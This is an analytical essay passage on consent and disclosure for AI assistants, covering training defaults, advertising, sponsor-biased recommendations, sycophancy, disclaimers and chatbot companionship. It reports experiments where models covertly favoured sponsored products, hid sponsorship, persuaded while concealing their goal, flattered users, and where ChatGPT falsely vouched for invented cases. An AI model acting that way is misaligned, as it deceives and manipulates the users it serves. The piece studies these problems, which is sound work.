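In "Murky Consent" (2024), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that consent to the use of personal data is mostly fictional. American law often treats people as having agreed if a company posted a notice and they didn't object. European law requires a clear action, but people click without understanding what will follow. Solove doubts that better notices can solve this, because people deal with too many companies and the later uses of their data are too hard to predict. He would keep consent but have the law treat it as "murky", giving companies only weak and limited permission. Companies would still have to respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks.

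The defaults for AI assistants support his diagnosis. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45 percent said that chatbot companies should never store health information and fewer than 29 percent accepted its use for training. The main assistants train on chats unless users turn that setting off, and most people leave defaults alone. If a company treats everyone who left the setting on as having consented, it will include many people who would have said no if asked. The survey is old and asked only about health information, but the gap between what people said they would accept and what the defaults allow is large.

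Solove's argument is less convincing where the choice is simple. If a user reads Anthropic's screen, understands that her chats will train later models, and leaves the switch on because she wants a better assistant, she has given something close to an autonomous authorisation, and it would be odd to call her consent fictional. But as with the terms at sign-up, the record doesn't show whether she read anything. Requiring each user to turn the switch on or off, with no default, would produce better evidence and might justify giving the answer more legal weight, but it would also give the company far fewer conversations to train on.

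Solove's approach would still let users agree to uses of their data, though a critic could object that weak consent leaves courts and regulators to decide what users ought to want. A woman with a rare disease, for example, might be glad to have her conversations improve a model that helps other patients, and she could agree to that. The provider just couldn't use her agreement to excuse careless storage or a use she had no reason to expect. Medicine already works this way, since a patient's signature doesn't excuse a surgeon who operates carelessly.

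On this view, the father's acceptance of the terms could cover storing his message so that ChatGPT can answer him and show him the conversation later. His acceptance would be a much weaker justification for training a model on the message, and weaker still for using the message to choose advertisements.

Some of these uses could also become impossible. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising and very little human access. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its assistant on hardware Meta can't see into, so users don't have to trust a promise that nobody at Meta will read what they write. But nobody at Meta could read the father's messages even if he wrote there that he was planning to kill himself.

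## Telling users whose interests shape the answers

In 1976 John Moore, who had a rare form of leukaemia, went to the UCLA Medical Center, where Dr David Golde recommended removing his spleen. By Moore's account, Golde already planned to use parts of the spleen for research and knew the cells might be worth a lot of money. For almost seven years afterwards Moore travelled from Seattle to give samples of blood, bone marrow and sperm, believing his health required it. Golde developed a cell line from Moore's cells, which the university patented. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to its stock and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000. Golde did not tell Moore about the research, the patent or his own financial interest.

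In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California rejected Moore's claim to own the cells taken from him but let him sue his doctor, Golde, for not disclosing his own interest in them. It held that a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest unrelated to the patient's health that may affect his medical judgement. This applied even if Moore needed the operation. A doctor with something to gain may be tempted to order a test that does the patient little good, and a reasonable patient would want to know about the doctor's interest when deciding how far to trust the advice.

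By analogy, a user would need to know who else gains from an assistant's answers and how often those answers are wrong. The assistant has no financial stake of its own, but the companies that train it, instruct it and pay for it do, so they would have to disclose their interests.

### The interests behind an answer

Suppose a woman with a bad back asks an assistant which mattress to buy. A mattress company may have paid to appear on her screen. The provider wants her to come back, since frequent users see more ads and are more likely to subscribe. Some assistants also put emotional pressure on people to keep chatting. The provider also wants her to like the answer. Providers train assistants partly on people's ratings, which can favour pleasant answers over accurate ones. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and blamed the flattery partly on a new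 training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

If she asks a furniture shop's chatbot instead, the shop's own interests may affect the answer. A deployer normally gives the model instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the conversation and that the customer doesn't see. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as to answer in Spanish or follow the shop's returns policy. But the shop could also tell the model to favour the mattresses with the highest profit margin.

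The provider also has products to sell and a reputation to protect. The woman could guess this if she asked whether a rival's assistant was better, but she might not think of it if she asked whether AI was likely to take her job.

*Moore* wouldn't require a provider to disclose all of this every time, because the rule covers only interests that may affect the advice. Marking a mattress ad as an ad is enough if it has no effect on the answer above it, but the customer should know if the shop has told its chatbot to prefer expensive mattresses. How much a provider must disclose therefore depends largely on whether it keeps advertising from influencing the answers.

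### What providers promise about ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries by October 21, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. The ads appear below the answer, with a label. Users who don't want them can pay for the Plus or Pro plan, or stay on the Free plan and accept fewer messages a day.

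OpenAI's main promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." On a help page, OpenAI adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter its responses.

Since then OpenAI has also let businesses reach users through chat agents in ChatGPT. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) describes Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September. Someone who sees an ad for a dining table can open a labelled chat with the seller's agent and ask whether the table will fit in their room. OpenAI keeps this chat separate from ChatGPT's own answers. In November it added the business agent, a version that companies can use for free. According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, OpenAI runs these agents itself, using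 instructions and product details from the business.

An OpenAI vice-president told Digiday that none of this buys a better place in ChatGPT's recommendations. He also said the details a business supplies could help ChatGPT mention it in more relevant conversations. A shop that gives OpenAI its catalogue may therefore appear more often than one that doesn't, even though neither paid for a recommendation.

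Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, that Claude would stay free of ads. VICE's *Anthropic says Claude stays ad free* quotes a further promise that Claude's responses won't be influenced by advertisers or include "third-party product placements our users did not ask ...". That wording doesn't cover Anthropic's own products. Even without ads, a company that relies on subscriptions gains when users like what they read and come back.

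Other companies use conversations to choose ads. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), Google uses both the user's query and the generated answer to place ads in AI Overviews (the summaries in its search results), and Microsoft uses signals from conversations to make ads more relevant.

A provider that sells advertising can still have a reason to give good answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that a model that better understands what a shopper wants also provides better information for matching ads to her. The provider's interests and the shopper's diverge when the best answer earns the provider and its advertisers nothing, for example if she should keep her old mattress and see a physiotherapist.

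### What an outsider can check

Anyone can see whether ads carry labels and stay outside the answer. Researchers could also test for crude favouritism by asking ChatGPT for mattress recommendations thousands of times before and after a brand starts advertising, and comparing the results with those for a similar brand that doesn't advertise. If the advertiser suddenly appeared much more often, OpenAI would need to explain why. If it didn't, that would be decent evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise, though only for mattresses during the month tested.

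Outsiders can't see what a provider rewards during training, what the hidden instructions contain, or which targets its product teams have to meet. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note that auditing such a system is hard without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

OpenAI's help page is also fairly narrow because it explains what advertisers can't do, while OpenAI makes its own decisions about the product. For example, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to end every answer by offering to compare prices, which would create more chances to show ads without any advertiser influencing a response. OpenAI's broader claim that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user would rule this out if true, but users have to take the company's word for it.

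Anthropic's pledge not to show sponsored links is easier to check, because a single one would break it, but its promise that advertisers have no influence is as hard to verify as OpenAI's.

### How models handle a sponsor

Researchers can get round some of this secrecy by writing the hidden instructions themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking agent. In their scenario, the booking company earned commission from some airlines, and the system prompt encouraged but did not require the model to favour them. The model had to recommend one of two flights to a customer, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

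Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64 percent of the time to people who seemed well off and 49 percent of the time to people who seemed poor. Two customers could therefore read the same notice about sponsorship and still get advice with different amounts of bias.

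In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when a model mentioned the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average, and left out the price 21 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the sponsor in the earlier test, and here it never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A deployer that finds its assistant gives fair recommendations therefore can't assume it will disclose sponsorship.

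Wu and colleagues put the sponsors into the model's instructions, which OpenAI says it doesn't do, so their results don't show that ads distort ChatGPT's answers. The results are more relevant to a travel site that builds its own assistant on someone else's model.

Such a site could tell the model to put customers first, but it would have to check that this worked. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in some cases choosing the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. Newer models may behave better, but a customer can't tell which model a travel site uses.

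### Two experiments on telling people

If the customer knew about the sponsor, she might discount the recommendation. Salvi and colleagues tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book to keep from a catalogue of about 5,500. (The researchers later had to pay them the book's price instead, but nobody knew this while choosing.) A computer had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

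| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

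The detection score is the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Some people in the labelled group may have seen the labels but thought that open advertising wasn't bias, so the group's low score doesn't mean that two-thirds of them overlooked the labels.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference on the search page or in the chat, but telling the chatbot to persuade people greatly increased the share who chose one. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 10 points. The labelled group took part about three weeks after the group that saw no labels, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the others. The labels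 may have helped somewhat, but people who saw them were still about twice as likely to choose a sponsored book as people who used the neutral chatbot.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. The computer picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. The harm is more obvious when a chatbot persuades someone to buy a plane ticket at twice the price.

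Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) got a more hopeful result with politics in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

Support rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. The label resembles what European law now requires of chatbots. It probably failed because participants already knew they were dealing with AI. At least 98 percent of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

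Other participants saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier.

This disclosure most likely worked better than the one in the bookshop because it gave people more information. Salvi and colleagues warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books, and labels showed which ones. But the strongest predictor of readers choosing a sponsored book was how much the chatbot criticized the other books with caveats and warnings, followed by how flatly it described them. Readers can't tell from a label on one novel that the lukewarm description of its rival is also part of the sales pitch. The card used by Rauchfleisch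 and Jungherr disclosed the whole plan.

A result from the end of Salvi and colleagues' experiment supports this. After they explained the experiment to participants, the share who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points, and the drop was the same whether or not people had seen labels. If the labels had already told people what mattered, the explanation should have made less difference to those who saw them.

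Differences in how the researchers measured influence may also explain part of the gap. Suppose a chatbot makes a reader rate one novel 10 points above another, and a disclosure cuts the difference to 5 points. She still picks the same novel. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would have recorded a large effect of the disclosure on her opinion, while Salvi and colleagues would have recorded none on her choice. If this is right, halving a chatbot's influence on opinions might not change many purchases.

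The card in the political experiment was also unusually damning. Most people would be on their guard after reading that a chatbot had orders to hide its purpose. An honest company wouldn't give that order, so its card would be milder and might do less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of their card mattered, and they warn that people may stop paying attention to it after seeing it many times. Testing a similar card in the bookshop would help show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

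For providers, though, the bookshop results already suggest that keeping advertisers out of the model's instructions matters more than the label. If OpenAI's ordinary ads work as the company describes, they are closer to the neutral chatbot than to the persuading one. Its Sponsored Agents may be closer to the persuading one, but each represents a single business, so users at least have reason to expect a sales pitch.

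A travel site could tell customers, "These airlines pay us. We have told this assistant to recommend their flights, even when others cost less." Few companies would want to publish that, and some would probably drop the instruction instead, which would protect even customers who never read notices. But a company could publish a misleading summary of its instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

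### When the assistant takes the user's side

Sycophancy, assistants' tendency to agree with users and flatter them, is harder to disclose than sponsorship because no advertiser pays for it and the system prompt may not mention it. It can come from training on what people like, so when an assistant gives a user an opinion about her own life, that opinion may reflect the provider's interest in users' approval.

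Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a 2026 study of chatbot sycophancy published in *Science*. The researchers found that chatbots from around mid-2025 endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They also had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were afterwards more likely to think they were in the right and less likely to think they should apologise. The researchers concluded that sycophancy was "both prevalent and harmful".

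Tappin thinks the experiments measured something real but don't show that using these chatbots makes people worse off, because harm depends on what they would have done otherwise. A man who has quarrelled with his brother might have complained to his wife, who may take his side more firmly than any chatbot. The humans behind the 49 percent figure were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit, who had no friendship to protect. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so part of the difference between the groups may come from that chatbot's unusual harshness.

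This is a good objection to the word "harmful", but it would be a weaker reason for saying nothing to users. Golde had to disclose his interests even if the operation was right for Moore, because they could have affected his advice. Similarly, the man would probably want to know that an assistant tends to favour whoever is typing, even if his wife favours him more. He knows that she loves him and allows for it, but he may think the assistant is neutral.

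A general notice that assistants can be agreeable would probably do as little as the AI label did. If the man is about to send his brother an angry letter, the assistant could tell him that it has heard only his side and that assistants like it tend to agree with their users. It could also offer to make the brother's case. Providers can help users who ignore the notice by measuring the tendency to agree before release and training against it, though training the assistant to condemn everyone would introduce another bias.

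### Whether disclosure can make the advice worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found a troubling side effect of disclosing conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, while other students, the advisers, could examine it closely and suggest a figure. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high.

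Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know this and about $24 when they did, so disclosure made the advice more biased. The guessers who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who weren't told.

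The researchers suggested that an adviser who expects the guesser to discount his figure may exaggerate to make up for it, and that he may also feel exaggerating is fair once the guesser has been warned.

There is little sign so far that language models react this way during a conversation. In the bookshop, the chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without labels, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. In the political experiment, the chatbot couldn't have reacted to the card, because its server never received data on which disclosure a person had seen.

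The company's managers could still react like the advisers. Once a travel site has a notice on the page, they may feel free to push sponsored flights harder. Training could have the same effect even if the managers don't feel this way. If the site rewards the model for sales while customers are reading the notice, training will reinforce whatever wording overcomes their doubts. The site could catch this by comparing how often the assistant recommends the more expensive flight before the notice goes up and a few months later.

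## Whether users understand what they are told

A provider cannot control what users take in from what it tells them. Suppose a woman who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, asks an AI assistant whether she can drink grapefruit juice with it. The assistant wrongly says yes. Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood, which can damage muscles. The provider displays a warning under the text box that the assistant can make mistakes and that she should check important information.

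### From seeing a notice to acting on it

She might see the line and, by that evening, remember some grey text but none of the words.

Even if she remembers the sentence, she may not understand it. She could repeat it exactly and still think that "mistakes" means spelling errors rather than false statements about a drug.

A user might understand what she is told without applying it to herself. For example, she might know that chatbots sometimes invent facts but assume this happens to people who ask trick questions, not simple ones like hers.

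A user who asks an AI assistant whether she can drink juice with her medicine may realise that the answer could be wrong and still not act on that doubt. The pharmacy may be closed, she may have thrown away the leaflet, and she may have already poured the juice.

A user could also act on the warning by asking the assistant whether it is sure, and still not find out whether the answer is right. *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023) describes a lawyer who did this. ChatGPT had made up court cases for him to cite, and when he asked it whether they were real, it said they were.

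Informed consent doesn't require every one of these steps. A patient who understands that an operation could paralyse her and goes ahead has consented, and the warning has not failed. Likewise, if the woman knows that the answer may be wrong and what could happen to her muscles, and drinks the juice anyway, she has understood the risk. So if a warning doesn't change what people do in an experiment, they may have ignored it, or they may have already known the risk and accepted it.

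Most experiments can't separate these explanations. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and others. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and only two of the 18 in the main table examined whether people doubted it.

### What people say they know

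Most Americans seem to know the disclaimer's basic point, that generative AI can make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people who matched the US population on age, income and other measures. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18 percent said rarely and 2 percent said never. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers.

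The researchers also asked whether people check what AI tells them. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75 percent said they did so at least sometimes. The true figure may be lower, since the answers were self-reported and people like to seem careful. About 11 percent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. That wouldn't help the woman with the juice, because nothing about the answer looks odd. One respondent trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet", and a warning that AI "can make mistakes" does little to correct that misunderstanding.

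Respondents also highlighted the wording they liked and disliked in sample notices. They preferred advice to verify results over statements that AI makes mistakes, and they liked phrases such as "constantly improving". Kelley and colleagues therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings, to explain how to check an answer, and to describe how their models are improving.

The last piece of advice is the weakest. Three of the five authors work for Google, which has its own assistant to promote. People can also like a sentence without learning anything from it, just as patients might prefer a consent form that said surgery was getting safer all the time. Some respondents asked for more useful information, such as how often AI is wrong and which subjects it handles best.

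### Experiments on general warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the wording of a real disclaimer on 186 medical students. For each of three ambiguous cases, students chose between two diagnoses and then read an argument for the other one, attributed to ChatGPT. A random group also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 percent of the time without the warning and 15.9 percent of the time with it.

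The paper's title is stronger than this result justifies. The students gave the advice about half the weight that people usually give advisers in such experiments, so there was little excess trust for a warning to remove. The estimate is also imprecise, since the warning could have cut the odds that a student changed their mind by about half or more than doubled them. Because the evidence in each case supported both diagnoses, changing one's mind wasn't clearly an error.

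*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) used questions with right answers. Its 400 participants answered hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the advice to be wrong. One group saw plain advice. The other groups saw advice that ended with a reminder to verify it, had uncertain words highlighted, or argued for an answer without naming it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

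| What people saw | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied but not named | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only change that made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but they don't mention the reminder's success, which counts against that claim.

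The study is still weak support for disclaimers. The reminder brought no reliable improvement on a second task, in which participants guessed how many beans were in a jar. The researchers made about a dozen such comparisons across the two tasks, so one of them could easily have reached statistical significance by chance. Participants had also just worked on each question themselves. They saw the reminder only four times, whereas someone who sees it every day may stop reading it.

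*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read a warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

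The plain AI banner had no detectable effect. People who saw either of the two explicit warnings trusted the chatbot less, but they were still about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the warning applied to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect, but the experiment didn't test for this.

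The contrast between trust and influence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The explicit warnings lowered trust by a small amount, 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered how strongly people believed they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and their data don't rule out an effect slightly larger than that. The warnings may have had a small effect on both trust and influence.

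A disclaimer could make people trust an assistant more if they take the admission that it can make mistakes as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that this happens. In total, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. The paragraphs had either no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. When asked to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them on a five-point scale, people gave an average of 3.40 for the bold version and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

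If people report moderate influence from a sentence they never saw, the scale isn't measuring what it should. The differences between placements weren't statistically significant. The evidence that disclaimers build trust comes from some participants' written comments, and most of those participants had master's degrees. Todkar didn't compare people's trust with the accuracy of the paragraphs, so the study can't show that anyone was overconfident. The idea is plausible but needs a better test.

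### Disclaimers inside the answers

Models have largely stopped including general warnings, which may not matter much if such warnings do so little. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from 2022 to 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each, and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a doctor or couldn't give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 to 0.97 percent for 2025.

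The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain. The researchers didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though it may help a patient more than "I am an AI". They sent their questions through programming interfaces, so the results don't cover the line under the text box. For medical images, they report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that one 2025 model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attached disclaimers to 69 percent of chest X-rays.

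Even at the start, the disclaimers were often missing where a mistake could be dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health, but in only 0.3 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions, the category that the woman's question about grapefruit juice would fall into.

### Mistaking a chatbot for a therapist

People can understand every sentence of a disclosure and still misunderstand what they are taking part in. Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz named one such mistake, confusing research with personal care, in *The Therapeutic Misconception* (1982). The paper drew on interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined research studies. In a clinical trial, patients may be assigned treatments at random, and a fixed protocol may stop doctors from adjusting the dose. Some patients were told this and still assumed that the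 doctors would choose whatever was best for them.

A user who treats a chatbot as a therapist may make a similar mistake. She may know it isn't human but still assume it has a therapist's duties, so that somebody follows her progress and would notice if she disappeared for a week. A banner that says "This chatbot is AI" doesn't correct this assumption, just as a patient can know he is in a study and still think its purpose is to treat him. The comparison with a study was almost literal in 2023, when Cleaveland and Newman observed that companies were calling their chatbots experiments, with users effectively as the subjects.

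The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect because a trial participant's confusion is easier to understand. The person running the study is often a doctor in a hospital and may be the participant's own doctor. A user of a general assistant has less reason to be confused, unless the provider advertises the assistant as therapy or it talks like a therapist. Trial participants may also give up treatment that a doctor would have tailored to them, whereas users may not have had a therapist in the first place.

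Some users who rely on chatbots for comfort know that the conversations are artificial. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who found the conversations emotionally significant even though they knew this, and some who still stressed the importance of human relationships.

A provider could find out how common the misconception is by asking people who discuss their mental health with its assistant what they think would happen if they stopped writing in the middle of a crisis. Anyone who expects a person to call has the misconception, even if they know the assistant is software.

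### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California have passed laws that require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised this approach in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human, and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment.

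Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could do harm. If a chatbot is the only thing that makes an isolated person feel supported, telling him that it isn't a person may make him feel more alone. They fear that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts by suggesting that the user can reach his companion only by dying. One young person who died by suicide had said in a final message that they wanted to join a chatbot.

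Good evidence supports the claim that reminders tell people nothing new. In the British political experiment, nearly everyone knew they were talking to AI even without a label. The idea that reminders cause harm is still a hypothesis. The final message shows that a user can have such a wish, but not that a reminder caused it. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no effect from a "not human" banner, but their participants had one short conversation about a conflict and weren't selected for loneliness.

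Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, but don't propose abolishing them. A reminder on a timer will sometimes interrupt someone who is writing about a death in the family. The therapeutic misconception also suggests different wording. A reminder such as "Nobody is watching this conversation, so call this number if you are in danger" would, if true, correct a more dangerous mistake than the belief that the chatbot is human.

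### What might help people understand

Doctors sometimes ask a patient to explain a treatment in her own words, and then correct any mistakes. In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve research volunteers' understanding. They found that longer conversations with a person seemed to help more than videos or better forms. Quizzing volunteers and correcting their answers also raised test scores, though some may just have memorised the answers.

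Similarly, when the woman first asks about a medicine, an assistant could ask how she would find out if its answer were wrong. If she says she would ask it again, it could explain why that won't work. This tests whether she can apply the warning to her own case, which repeating the disclaimer would not do. But the medical evidence comes from volunteers who expected to go through a consent process, and a user in a hurry may type anything to get past the question.

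Teaching people before they need an answer would avoid interrupting them. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop improved how students at one school used a chatbot on science problems. One measure was whether they noticed that a suggested prompt left out information the task required. But class schedules determined which students attended, and the researchers tested them only two days later.

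Another remedy is a facts label, a standard summary like the nutrition panel on food. In *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) propose one for mental health tools that use AI. They developed it within a committee of the American Psychiatric Association, and its basic layer aims for a sixth-grade reading level. The label would directly address the therapeutic misconception by telling users whether the tool is suitable in a crisis and where to turn if it isn't.

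Moon and colleagues' label is long, with 40 fields in eight sections, and only seven of the fields are mainly for clinicians. They acknowledge that it still needs formal testing. They cite earlier research in which information about an AI device's performance and oversight increased people's trust and their intention to use it, but this doesn't show that people understood the device's risks. Performance figures also need explaining. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85 percent accuracy on MMLU, a standard test of AI models, would mean to an everyday user.

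There is better evidence for warnings tied to the answer the assistant has just given. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. In a 2025 experiment covered in the same review, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues think this is because a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete.

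The woman would therefore probably gain more from a link to the simvastatin leaflet than from three paragraphs about why juice is harmless. But none of the studies in the review compared risky topics with safe ones, so it isn't known whether people would take more care over medicines than over recipes.

The assistant could also express uncertainty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. Another study in Blanchard and colleagues' review found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's expressed confidence matched its accuracy.

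Bo and colleagues tried highlighting the places where a model's choice of next word was uncertain, which is different from uncertainty about a fact. People rejected bad advice more often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often, although the second difference may have been due to chance. Expressing uncertainty also fails when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. If its answer about grapefruit juice is wrong in this way, it will come with no warning, and a user who is used to seeing warnings may find their absence reassuring.

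### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring companies and professionals to inform people generally fail, whether the subject is loans, surgery or online contracts. They doubt that better design can fix this. Such a law works only if legislators identify the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it. But people mostly don't want to read and use the information. They prefer to make fewer decisions, and when they must decide, they look for advice rather than data. Many also lack the reading or numerical skills needed to understand the disclosures.

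Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators lengthen disclosures over time, and that each one competes with all the others a person meets that day, so even a short notice adds to a load nobody could get through. They think simplifying doesn't solve the problem, because a simple notice about a complicated choice leaves out things that matter. Legislators keep using disclosure because it seems cheap and few people object to it, and it may take the place of rules that would do more good.

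Much of the evidence on AI assistants fits this account. The line under the text box is short and accurate, but it tells most users nothing new. When experts try to leave nothing out, the result can be a label with 40 fields. People often turn to an assistant because they want advice rather than another document to read.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is much less persuasive against information that people get when they are making the decision it concerns. The woman asking about grapefruit juice wants one fact, and checking it against a linked leaflet might take her a minute. They could reply that companies will warn about everything, which is a real danger if the law judges companies by what they display.

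In "Performance-Based Consumer Law" (2015), the legal scholar Lauren Willis suggests requiring companies to show, through independent testing, that enough of their customers understand the important costs and risks. Providers would then have little reason to keep a sentence that didn't help anyone understand. Testers could ask a sample of people who had just received an answer about a medicine how likely it was to be wrong and how they would check it. This would improve understanding overall, but if a provider passed with 90 percent, one user in ten would still not have understood.

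Disclosure can also help people who never read it. If a provider publishes how often its assistant gets drug interactions wrong, a pharmacist or a journalist may notice and press the provider to fix the problem. This is a good reason to require publication, and it might protect users better than any notice could. But it wouldn't mean they had consented to the risk.

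## Capacity of adults, including people in crisis or with cognitive impairment

Even a good, well-timed explanation won't help a user who can't understand it or apply it to herself. When doctors face this problem with a patient, they ask whether she has the capacity to make the decision. Many judge capacity by four abilities that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso described in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment* (1988).

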